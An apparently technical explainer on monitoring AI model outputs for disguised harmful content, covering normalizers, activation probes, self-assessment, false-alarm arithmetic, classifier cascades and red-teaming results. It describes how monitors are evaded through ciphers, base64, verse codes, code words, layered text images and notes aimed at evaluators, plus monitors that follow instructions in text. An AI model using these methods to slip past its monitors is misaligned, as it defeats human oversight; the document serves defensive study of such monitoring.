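Vision-language models are somewhat less accurate when they read text from pictures, even when the text is ordinary. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested models on the same questions as text and as pictures of text. On knowledge questions, their accuracy was 15.2 percentage points lower with pictures on average. Large letters and standard fonts nearly closed the gap, which is encouraging for a monitor because its operator chooses the font and size.

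The gap between people and models is much bigger on harder pictures. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) printed the two halves of eight-letter words on top of each other, one half in red and the other in green. Ten people read them without difficulty, but no model, including GPT-5, got more than about 20% right. On Chinese idioms made from spliced characters, the best model scored 5.2%.

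*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer models. The study used a font that draws one letter in thin outlines and another in soft shading at the same spot, so each picture contains two messages.

| | Outlined text, large picture | Shaded text, large picture | Outlined text, small picture | Shaded text, small picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
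| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Six models | 80.3–99.7% | 0–1% | 0% | 93.7–100% |

The large pictures were 512 pixels on each side and the small ones 64. Shrinking removed the outlines, and the models could then read the shading about as well as people could. They had already been able to recognize the letters in the shading, but the sharp outlines hid them. Explicitly describing the two layers didn't help with the large pictures.

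An ordinary chatbot can't print red letters over green ones in its replies, so these results matter most for systems that write web pages or produce images. Plain text can create a similar effect by arranging hundreds of small characters into one large letter. Reading a shrunken copy as well as the full-size one might help with such letters, though neither study tried it.

A monitor may not need images of text to learn about the shapes of characters. Seth and colleagues compared their image-based model with one that used only the bytes of the altered word. The two predicted whether people could read the word almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.91 for the image model and 0.89 for the byte model. The image model was clearly better only at deciding which of two spellings was more legible, with 86% accuracy against 77%.

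### Scoring several versions of a reply

Each of these designs recovers different disguises, so an operator may want to use several normalizers, N₁ to Nₖ. The rule from the previous section then becomes

flag the reply if max(s(x), s(N₁(x)), …, s(Nₖ(x))) > τ

The following example uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.80.

| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | QWRkIGFuYW5hcw== | 0.10 |
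| Decoded | Add ananas | 0.55 |
| Decoded and then translated | Add pineapple | 0.95 |

The monitor blocks the reply because the highest score is above the threshold. The three scores average 0.53 and only one exceeds the threshold, so an average or a majority vote would let the reply through. Voting makes sense when every version is a slightly noisy copy of the same text. Here most normalizers are useless for any given disguise, and the monitor needs only one that works.

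*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to prompts. Its method defends against strings of meaningless words added to a harmful request to confuse a filter. It erases words from the prompt in many ways and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the added string is short enough, one version is the original request, so the method catches every request the filter would have caught without the string. Decoding base64 with a program offers a comparable guarantee because the program restores the text exactly, whereas a language model may decode it wrongly.

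### The cost in false alarms

Each extra version is another opportunity to flag a harmless reply. Let A₁ to Aₘ be the events that the monitor flags version 1 to version m of a harmless reply, counting the original as a version. The rule raises a false alarm if at least one of these events occurs. Adding up the separate rates counts each such reply at least once, and more than once if several versions are flagged. Therefore

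P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₘ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₘ)

If five versions each have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is at most 0.5%, which occurs when no two versions flag the same harmless reply. If the versions were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.499%. If all five always flagged the same replies, it would stay at 0.1%. Real systems should fall between these extremes, because most normalizers leave most harmless replies nearly unchanged.

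An operator who can accept a total false-positive rate of only 0.1% could set a stricter threshold for each version, so that each flags 0.02% of harmless replies. That is safe but usually stricter than necessary. It is better to score every version of each reply in a large harmless sample, record the highest score for each reply, and choose the threshold that 0.1% of those highest scores exceed. In both cases the scores must come from the normalized texts, because if a normalizer produces strange output, the monitor may flag that output more often than the original text.

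When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, its accuracy on harmless prompts fell as they had it check more versions of each prompt. A small classifier did better, and still passed 98.3% of harmless prompts when the method erased up to 30 consecutive tokens at any position. Its training data included shortened harmless prompts, which suggests that a monitor should also be trained on normalized harmless replies.

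The number of versions can grow quickly. When the method could erase tokens from anywhere in the prompt, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens to 28 seconds for up to six. Combining normalizers also adds many versions because their order can matter, as it did in the base64 example. Four normalizers, each used at most once and in any order, give 65 versions including the original. If each version had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the upper bound on the combined rate would be 6.5%. An operator therefore has to choose a few sequences that make sense, such as decoding before translating.

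### How a normalizer fails

A language model may refuse to decode or translate a dangerous text. The monitor then scores the refusal instead of the decoded text and lets the original through. Sharma and colleagues' decoding prompt starts the model's answer with a sentence agreeing to decode the message, which should make a refusal less likely. The software should also detect refusals and treat them as failures, perhaps by sending the text to a helpful-only model. Testing for this weakness requires material from the domain that the monitor guards, because a normalizer has no reason to refuse harmless text such as recipes with pineapple.

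A model trained to be polite may instead leave out the harmful content when it translates the text. The tasks in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) show how easily restoring text can be mixed with detoxifying it. Models have to restore the original wording of neutral text, but for toxic text they have to restore it and remove the toxicity at the same time. A website might want to detoxify comments before displaying them, but a normalizer that has learned to do this would remove the toxic content before the monitor reads the text.

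Normalizers also invent content. In the study with two-layer pictures, Gemini 3.6 Flash reported an average of 1.87 texts per large picture when told that there were two, but it got the shaded text fully right only 0.7% of the time. Most of the models' wrong answers were unrelated to the real message. Invented text can cause a false alarm in a monitor, and in an evaluation it can make a harmless reply count as a successful attack. Telling the model that something is hidden seems to make it invent more, so the instructions should let it answer that it found nothing.

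A language model can also mistake words in a reply for instructions and do something other than rewrite the text. Sharma and colleagues told their decoder to ignore any decoding instruction to change the content, since those instructions came from a model that had read the user's prompt. Such a warning helps only when the model obeys it. A base64 program can't follow instructions in the text, which is a good reason to use programs wherever they can do the job. Scoring the original as well limits the damage from all these failures, but only when the monitor can read it.

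*DecipherGuard*, *Reflex-Guard* and *Baszta* measure how well a filter classifies prompts after normalization. They don't measure how often a normalizer refuses to process a guarded model's reply, omits part of it, invents content or follows instructions in it. An operator can measure these failures separately by transforming plain-text replies and comparing the normalizer's output with the originals.

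Normalization can delay the reply, and how long depends on the disguise. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a program can decode "cGlu" as "pin" before the rest of "pineapple" arrives. A translator may have to wait for the end of a sentence, because in German, for example, "nicht" (not) can be the last word. A text written backwards from its last letter to its first makes little sense until the model has finished. The operator can hold back each sentence until the monitor has scored the normalized version, or show it immediately and accept that the user may read a sentence or two before the monitor stops the reply.

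## Probes and self-assessment: monitors that use the model's own computation

A normalizer has to work out what a disguised reply means, but the guarded model may already have done so. If the model answers a question about pizza with "cGluZWFwcGxl" (Base64 for "pineapple"), it probably computed something about pineapples along the way, so a monitor that reads its activations might not need to decode the text. The same could apply to code words, because a model that writes "cut off the guest's leafy crown" has to keep track of what "the guest" is.

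This is a hypothesis. The activations may not contain the meaning of the disguised text, or they may contain it in a form the monitor hasn't learned to recognize. Ball and colleagues' theorems don't settle the question, since they don't cover monitors with access to a model's internals.

### From activations to a score

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, the simplest kind, on Claude Sonnet 4. At each token t, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers. The probe joins these lists into one long list, ψₜ, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results together with a constant, b:

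zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

The raw score zₜ can be any number, and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. Training adjusts only W and b, not the guarded model.

Such a probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

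In training, the probe averages each raw score with the 15 before it:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The running average used in deployment gives more weight to recent tokens. It also saves memory, because the software stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

### Why a harmless opening should not count against a reply

If the loss treats every position alike, the probe learns to give intermediate scores to innocent openings such as "Spread the sauce, then add", because both permitted and forbidden replies begin with those words. The operator then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, so the monitor misses more forbidden replies.

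Cunningham and colleagues' softmax weighting avoids this. In full, the loss is:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

The sum in the second formula runs over all positions, so the weights add up to 1. The parameter τ is a temperature, not the monitor's threshold. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very high one gives all positions nearly equal weight. The paper sets τ to 1.

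The table applies the formula to invented replies with four positions each. The scores are already smoothed.

| Reply | Scores | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple, caught at the end | −4, −4, −4, 3 | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Pineapple, missed | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Mushrooms, passed | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mushrooms, false alarm at the end | −4, −4, −4, 3 | 0.78 | 3.04 |

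With equal weights, a probe that scores the pineapple reply correctly still incurs a large penalty for its low scores on the opening. The softmax removes almost all of that penalty. A probe that gives the pineapple a low score too is still penalized, because four equally low scores get equal weights. The softmax also greatly increases the penalty for the false alarm, which suits a streaming monitor that stops the reply at the first flag.

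The weights depend on how high a score is, not on how far it is from zero. Otherwise, the −4 scores on the opening would outweigh the 3 on the fruit, and the old problem would return.

### Seven thousand red-team exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the exchanges came from participants whose work was used to train the classifiers. They gave every monitor both sides of the conversation and set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat.

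The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Probes that used only some of the model's layers let more attacks through.

The best result came from combining the probe with the Haiku classifier by averaging their raw scores. Suppose a reply contains a code word, and the classifier gives it −1 while the probe gives it 4. The average is 1.5, or a probability of 82%, so a high probe score can outweigh a slightly negative classifier score. Cunningham and colleagues chose the exact weights on the test data, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did nearly as well.

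Combining two separate classifiers helped much less than combining the probe with the Haiku classifier. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, and Cunningham and colleagues infer that the probe's errors are more independent. Anthropic likewise describes the two kinds of monitor as complementary. LLM judges on the same panel often don't make independent errors.

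The reason for the independence is less clear. The probe may benefit from the guarded model's own interpretation of what it is writing, as hypothesized. But Sonnet 4 is also a different and larger model than Haiku 4.5, and that alone could produce different errors. A probe on another large model that processes the same finished exchanges would help separate the two explanations.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The 7,000 exchanges don't test this, since their writers weren't trying to get past the probe. In later red-teaming of the production system, which includes a probe, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. They would have found about 1.7 at the rate for the earlier cascade, which had no probe, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

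### Probes on ciphers

Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for disguised replies. The closest available test is in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, which trained probes for three open models on attacks that scatter a request or disguise the reply. The test set combined about 7,000 harmful red-team exchanges with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The paper's new probe scored 94% to 96% on the area under the ROC curve, measured with extra weight on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters most to operators.

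Most WildChat conversations are neither disguised nor about biology, so a probe could do well here just by detecting the subject or unusual text. On a second collection, where the permitted and forbidden conversations were all about biology, the same method scored only 67% to 74%.

The paper's cipher experiment tests the hypothesis more directly by applying probes to inputs in five character-level ciphers. When the guarded model, Llama 3.1, couldn't read the ciphers, the ordinary area under the ROC curve was about 60%, close to guessing. After the model was fine-tuned to understand them, the figure rose to as much as 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text, even though the probe wasn't retrained. A probe that reacted only to the presence of a cipher would have been less likely to improve. The result supports the idea that activations carry the meaning of disguised text if the model understands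 the disguise. That condition is mild for an output monitor, since a model that can't use a cipher can't write a useful answer in it.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) examines attacks in which customers fine-tune a model to use a secret code whose key never appears in the conversation. It compares four monitors on harmful requests to fine-tuned versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of the codes hid the message in ordinary-looking verse. The table shows the share of requests each monitor caught.

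| Monitor | Five character ciphers | Verse code in the probe's training | Verse code new to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| A separate Claude model | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model, judging the input itself | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Linear probe | 96.8–100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The probe scored very well, but the test contained no harmless text in cipher, so a monitor that flagged every coded message would have scored 100%. Both language-model monitors were also instructed to reject encrypted messages. The study therefore shows that a probe can detect unfamiliar codes, including one that looks like poetry, but not that it can distinguish harmless coded text from the coded text it should flag.

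The study also found that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and that adding one family of ciphers to the training data helped a lot. This seems to conflict with the Llama 3.1 cipher experiment, in which the probe needed no retraining. One possible reason is that some of the probes in that paper had already learned from disguised replies. Another is that the added ciphers taught the 2025 probe to treat any cipher as harmful.

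### Stories, long texts and alarming words

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings guided the use of probes against cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. They tested the probes only on prompts, but one set of prompts resembles restyled text. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a narrative containing each harmful request, and the researchers checked that the narrative still drew a harmful answer.

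The chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as an LLM judge, each missed 8.6% of the plain requests. The probe missed 42.5% of the narratives, and the judge missed 20.7%. Here the probe was more sensitive to the surface of the text than the judge, which read the text itself. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest. With a different way of combining token scores, the same probe missed only 23.0% of the narratives, but it flagged nearly twice as many harmless cybersecurity questions.

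How a probe combines scores matters even more in long texts. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because the harmless tokens outweighed the few harmful ones. Their chosen probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed 3%. An output monitor for long replies needs a similar method, or it could miss a single line about pineapple in a cookbook.

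Probes may also respond to words more than to meaning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested whether probes for harmful requests detect anything beyond vocabulary, and concluded that they do "only partly". The probes clearly beat a word-based method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe that depends on alarming words would be a poor monitor for a reply that replaces them with a harmless phrase like "the guest".

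*Segment-Level Coherence* tries to reduce this dependence. Its training method averages the eight highest-scoring stretches of an exchange, so a single alarming term isn't enough to flag it. At a 1% false-positive rate, this method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. Long technical conversations between experts still caused false alarms.

None of these studies ran a decisive test of the hypothesis. In such a test, the guarded model would write both permitted and forbidden replies, each in plain text, base64, verse and code words. A probe trained only on the plain-text replies would then have to tell permitted from forbidden replies in the other three forms.

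### A review straight after the reply

A probe reduces the model's computation to one number. Self-assessment instead has the model use its full abilities to judge the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has used it since June 2026:

1. Claude finishes its reply.
2. The software adds a short instruction, along the lines of "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation".
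3. Claude writes a brief assessment. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a reason in one sentence.
4. The software records the assessment and leaves it out of the conversation, so the user never sees it.

The review takes little compute because the intermediate results for the whole conversation are still in memory. A separate judge would have to process the conversation from the beginning.

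For transformed text, the main advantage of self-assessment is that the model reviews its own reply. It has the prompt that defines "the guest", and it can usually read any cipher it can write. A smaller monitor may not be able to, as Haiku 4.5 could not read some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. This advantage is an inference from the design, because Anthropic has not published separate results for disguised replies.

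A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives more details of the training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. The training loss covered only the assessments, so that Claude would not learn to imitate the misuse in the conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for using the right format, flagging the right conversations, naming the harm correctly, noting refusals and setting a priority close to the stronger model's.

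Larger models caught far more violations. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models caught about 16% at a 1% false-positive rate, and the largest caught 96%. In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, and Claude still caught nearly as many of those violations as before. This is good evidence that the skill transfers to new kinds of harm, but the experiment didn't test new kinds of disguise.

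### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger model prompted to act as a classifier. With false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had flagged and 94% of those it had treated as high-priority. These figures measure agreement between the two monitors, not the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment catches.

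Suppose 100 conversations contain forbidden talk of pineapple. The stronger classifier flags 70 and misses the other 30, all of them disguised. Self-assessment flags 55 of those 70, an agreement rate of 79%. That rate is the same whether self-assessment catches none of the disguised conversations or all of them, though it would catch 55% of the 100 in the first case and 85% in the second. If the stronger classifier's labels also determine which conversations count as harmless, the 30 extra correct catches in the second case would be counted as false alarms.

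The comparison is therefore least informative about text that the stronger classifier can't interpret. Also, because Claude learned from a stronger model's assessments, high agreement with a strong classifier may partly reflect shared mistakes. However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This shows that self-assessment adds to what those methods find, but it doesn't measure how much misuse self-assessment misses.

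### When the prompt has misled the model

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model may also undermine the model's review of that answer. A small outside classifier is less able to interpret the text, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it.

How serious this is depends on how the prompt succeeded. Some prompts hide the harm so well that the model doesn't recognize it. If Claude answers a harmful question because it looks like chemistry homework, it may well call the conversation harmless a moment later. Other prompts lead the model to answer even though it can recognize the request as harmful, perhaps by having it play a character with no rules. If the model is then told to assess the conversation, it may report the harm, especially since it can now read the harmful reply. A user can also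 write text aimed at the review, like the notes to the evaluator that reversed some judges' verdicts in Subramanian's tests.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a probe on the first few tokens of a reply can detect harmful answers in some attacks where checks on the prompt's activations fail.

In the fine-tuning study, the tampered model caught more harmful requests on the two verse codes than the separate Claude model did, presumably because it had learned the codes. But the attackers had not tried to corrupt its judgment. According to the paper, they could have, because whoever chooses the training data can also teach the model to approve its own misuse. A separate monitor is therefore more important for customized models than for ones that only the developer has trained.

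An exchange classifier shares part of the weakness, because it also reads the user's prompt. But it has different weights and a single task, so an attacker who has found a prompt that works on Claude still has to find one that works on the classifier.

### Blocking during the reply or detecting misuse afterwards

A probe can stop a reply in mid-sentence, while self-assessment runs after the reply is complete. Anthropic uses self-assessment mainly to find accounts that need investigation. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested it to block attacks, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The article explains that attackers learn from each block what triggered it, so they can change the wording and try again.

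Suppose a monitor flags 80% of an attacker's attempts, each independently. If every flag leads to a block, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of getting at least one answer. If the flags are silent, the monitor has a chance of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, of missing all ten attempts. An operator can also record blocked attempts, but the attacker then knows that something is wrong and may move to another account.

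Real attempts are not independent. If the monitor can't interpret a certain text transformation, for example, it may miss every attempt that uses it, however long it monitors the account.

Detection afterwards also allows a looser threshold. A 1% false-positive rate is ten times what Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat, and would annoy many users if each false alarm cut off an answer. A silent false alarm only adds to the reviewers' work, which the operator can reduce by looking for repeated flags. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the day's flags by organization every night and passes accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. According to the same article, one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single business customer.

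The user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews a flag. Fraud usually takes many conversations, so closing the account can still prevent most of the harm. But one complete reply may be enough to help someone make a weapon, so the operator needs a monitor that can stop the reply before the user receives all of it.

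## False alarms, cost and testing in deployment

A monitor that can cut off a reply will sometimes cut off a harmless one. Since nearly all exchanges with a chatbot are harmless, even a very accurate monitor raises more false alarms than correct ones. These false alarms limit how low an operator can set the threshold, and so how much transformed text the monitor can catch.

### A hundred harmful exchanges in ten million

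Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 break a rule. Its monitor catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. That produces 95 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, or about one correct alarm in 54.

The calculation is easier to follow with odds. Before the monitor runs, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 100 to 9,999,900. A flag multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate:

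odds after a flag = (100 / 9,999,900) × (0.95 / 0.0005) ≈ 0.019

The flag raises the odds 1,900-fold, and the exchange is still probably harmless. The table keeps detection at 95% and varies the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 4.4 million | 0.002% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

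The number of flags is a very poor measure of how much harm the monitor catches, so operators have to measure detection with tests. If every harmful reply were written in an encoding that the monitor couldn't read, the number of flags would drop from about 5,095 to 5,000, and chance alone could easily produce a change that small.

The same calculation applies to extra defenses. Suppose three of the five missed replies are transformed text, and a normalizer would catch all three but add 0.01 percentage points to the false-positive rate. It would cause 1,000 more false alarms, or about 333 per extra catch, compared with 53 per catch without it. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a rule about pathogens, but not for one about a harmless topic such as pineapple.

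### The price of a robust prototype

The prototype of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, but it resisted human attackers well. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws. They estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours reflects the low end of that interval. No participant got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and none got more than six answers that were about as detailed as that model's.

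A monitor that blocks nearly half of everything is bound to be hard to get past, so this result is weak evidence of what a usable monitor can withstand. The successor raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%, but Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks.

Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 went less well. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chats with the guarded model in a week. Four teams earned a total of $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. The two programs had different participants and durations, so the lower refusal rate may not fully explain the difference.

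### Cascades

A cascade saves computation by running a compute-intensive classifier only when a lighter one flags something suspicious. In Cunningham and colleagues' first version, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a classifier three times its size, which either blocks each one or lets it through. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the first stage's threshold can be low.

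If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and r is the share of traffic that reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + r · c₂ = 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

with the larger classifier's cost set at 1. The cascade should then cost 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier should account for 77% of the bill, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The actual saving was smaller. Their figures imply that the cascade cost about 55% as much as the larger classifier alone.

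The production version replaces the small classifier with a probe on the guarded model, which takes almost no compute to run. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The outcome then depends on a weighted average of the two raw scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the larger classifier. Anthropic ran it for a month from December 1, 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without blocking anything.

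| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output-only classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The production system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the oldest system still added about 23.7%.

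The evidence on refusals is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. They set that version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, while Sharma and colleagues had allowed up to 5% of single-turn WildChat conversations to be refused. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a stricter limit on false alarms. The production system also flagged more traffic than the cascade it replaced, which would mean about 1,400 more interrupted exchanges in the invented stream.

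Cascades are particularly weak against transformed text because the second classifier receives only the replies that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags only 40% of replies in some cipher, the system can't catch more than 40% of them, however well the larger classifier decodes the cipher. But the first stage doesn't have to decode a reply to flag it. Odd spelling can be a good reason to check a reply further, though not to block it. An operator could escalate anything that looks encoded or garbled and run slow normalizers only on that small share of traffic.

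OpenAI described a different first stage in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, a document published with the model. The card, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, calls this stage "a fast, topical classifier" that decides whether content is related to biology. A monitor that uses more compute then examines the biology-related content. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic filter should catch a plainly worded biology question that doesn't look like a jailbreak, but it may miss one whose reply calls the reagents "food flavorings", because the topic appears to be cooking. I think testing both approaches on the same disguised replies would show which misses more of them.

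### What one vulnerability can establish

In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system, after 30 hours of work. It did not yield answers to all eight target questions. The discovery rate is the lowest in the table, but with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries, which includes the rates of all the older systems. At the oldest system's rate, participants would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding no more than one.

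Finding no failures is informative only after a lot of testing. As a rule of thumb, if n attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. Showing that a system has fewer than five vulnerabilities per million queries would take about 600,000 queries without finding one.

The testing program also changed between systems. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions with their grading criteria, which helped them work more efficiently. The later systems may have faced a harder test. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the free access for other things. This rule could also exclude queries from someone whose disguises nearly always worked.

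Test results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered on the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

### A test for transformed text

These programs count attacks that succeed by any means, so they can't show how well a monitor handles altered text. A test of that starts with pairs of plain replies and transformed copies. If the monitor flags "Top it with pineapple" but passes the same sentence in base64, the encoding must be the cause. The set needs permitted replies as well as forbidden ones, and the monitor should use its deployment threshold. Where possible, the guarded model should write the transformed copies, because a script may apply a cipher far more accurately than the model can.

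Suppose the monitor catches 190 forbidden replies in plain form, and the testers transform all of them. People then try to read the transformed copies without seeing the originals, using whatever tools an ordinary user would have.

| | Monitor catches | Monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| People can recover the content | 140 | 20 |
| People can't recover the content | 10 | 20 |

The monitor misses 40 of the 190 copies (21%), but half of those are too garbled to help anyone. It misses 12.5% of the readable copies. A copy should count as readable only if readers can restore the details that matter, such as quantities and times.

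The test also needs transformations that the developers kept out of training. It is better to hold out whole families than single ciphers, since the training data may contain a close relative of a held-out cipher. The test must transform the replies, not just the prompts. Combinations need separate tests, since a monitor that can read French and decode base64 may still fail on French encoded in base64. Ten transformations give 90 ordered pairs, so testers will usually have to test only a sample of them.

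Harmless controls should include the same transformations, along with ordinary Russian, Persian, Spanish, mathematics and computer code. The overall false-positive rate can be low even when the monitor has a serious problem in one language. If 1% of harmless traffic is in Persian, and the monitor flags 1% of that traffic and 0.05% of the rest, the overall rate is only about 0.06%, but Persian speakers get false alarms at 20 times the rate of other users.

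Measuring such low rates takes large samples. If a monitor flags none of 1,000 harmless Persian replies, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the same rule of thumb. Lowering that limit to 0.05% takes about 6,000 replies with no flags. Each additional language needs another 6,000 or so, but harmless replies are easy to collect.

A fixed test set also becomes less useful as developers tune their monitor to it. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this and recommend regular testing by people, who can change their approach when something fails. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes direct access to classifier scores, which a real attacker would not have. With a score, a tester can tell whether a change to the text brought it closer to getting through, even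 when the monitor still blocks it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes from the company's August report that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels are.

### Automated red teaming against the bug bounties

Programs can now adapt as well. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (October 2026) reported a comparison between an automated red-teaming system and the bounty programs that the company had run on its biological-weapons classifiers from April 20 to September 11. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of production classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

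The three generations of classifier probably share some weaknesses, so the 24 comparisons are not independent, but the result is too lopsided for that to matter much. It is less clear how well the automated system would find many different kinds of weakness, because the score for each pair compares only the best attack from each side. Anthropic judges the automated findings more substantial in aggregate too. The announcement doesn't break the attacks down by type, so it gives no separate result for transformed text.

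An operator with such a system can attack each new classifier for two days before releasing it. Outsiders may eventually build similar systems, and the experts who broke the cascade were already using automated tools. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting.

### Replies that went around the monitor

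Some of the worst failures occurred outside the classifier. One was the programming error in the 2025 prototype that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the output. Testing the classifier on stored text would not have revealed this error, because the classifier itself had worked correctly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the system end to end.

A larger failure came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, mostly vetted by outside vendors, had around 133 million exchanges on those platforms. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

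Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The model read only what people wrote, so it could miss the same things as an input classifier. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist.

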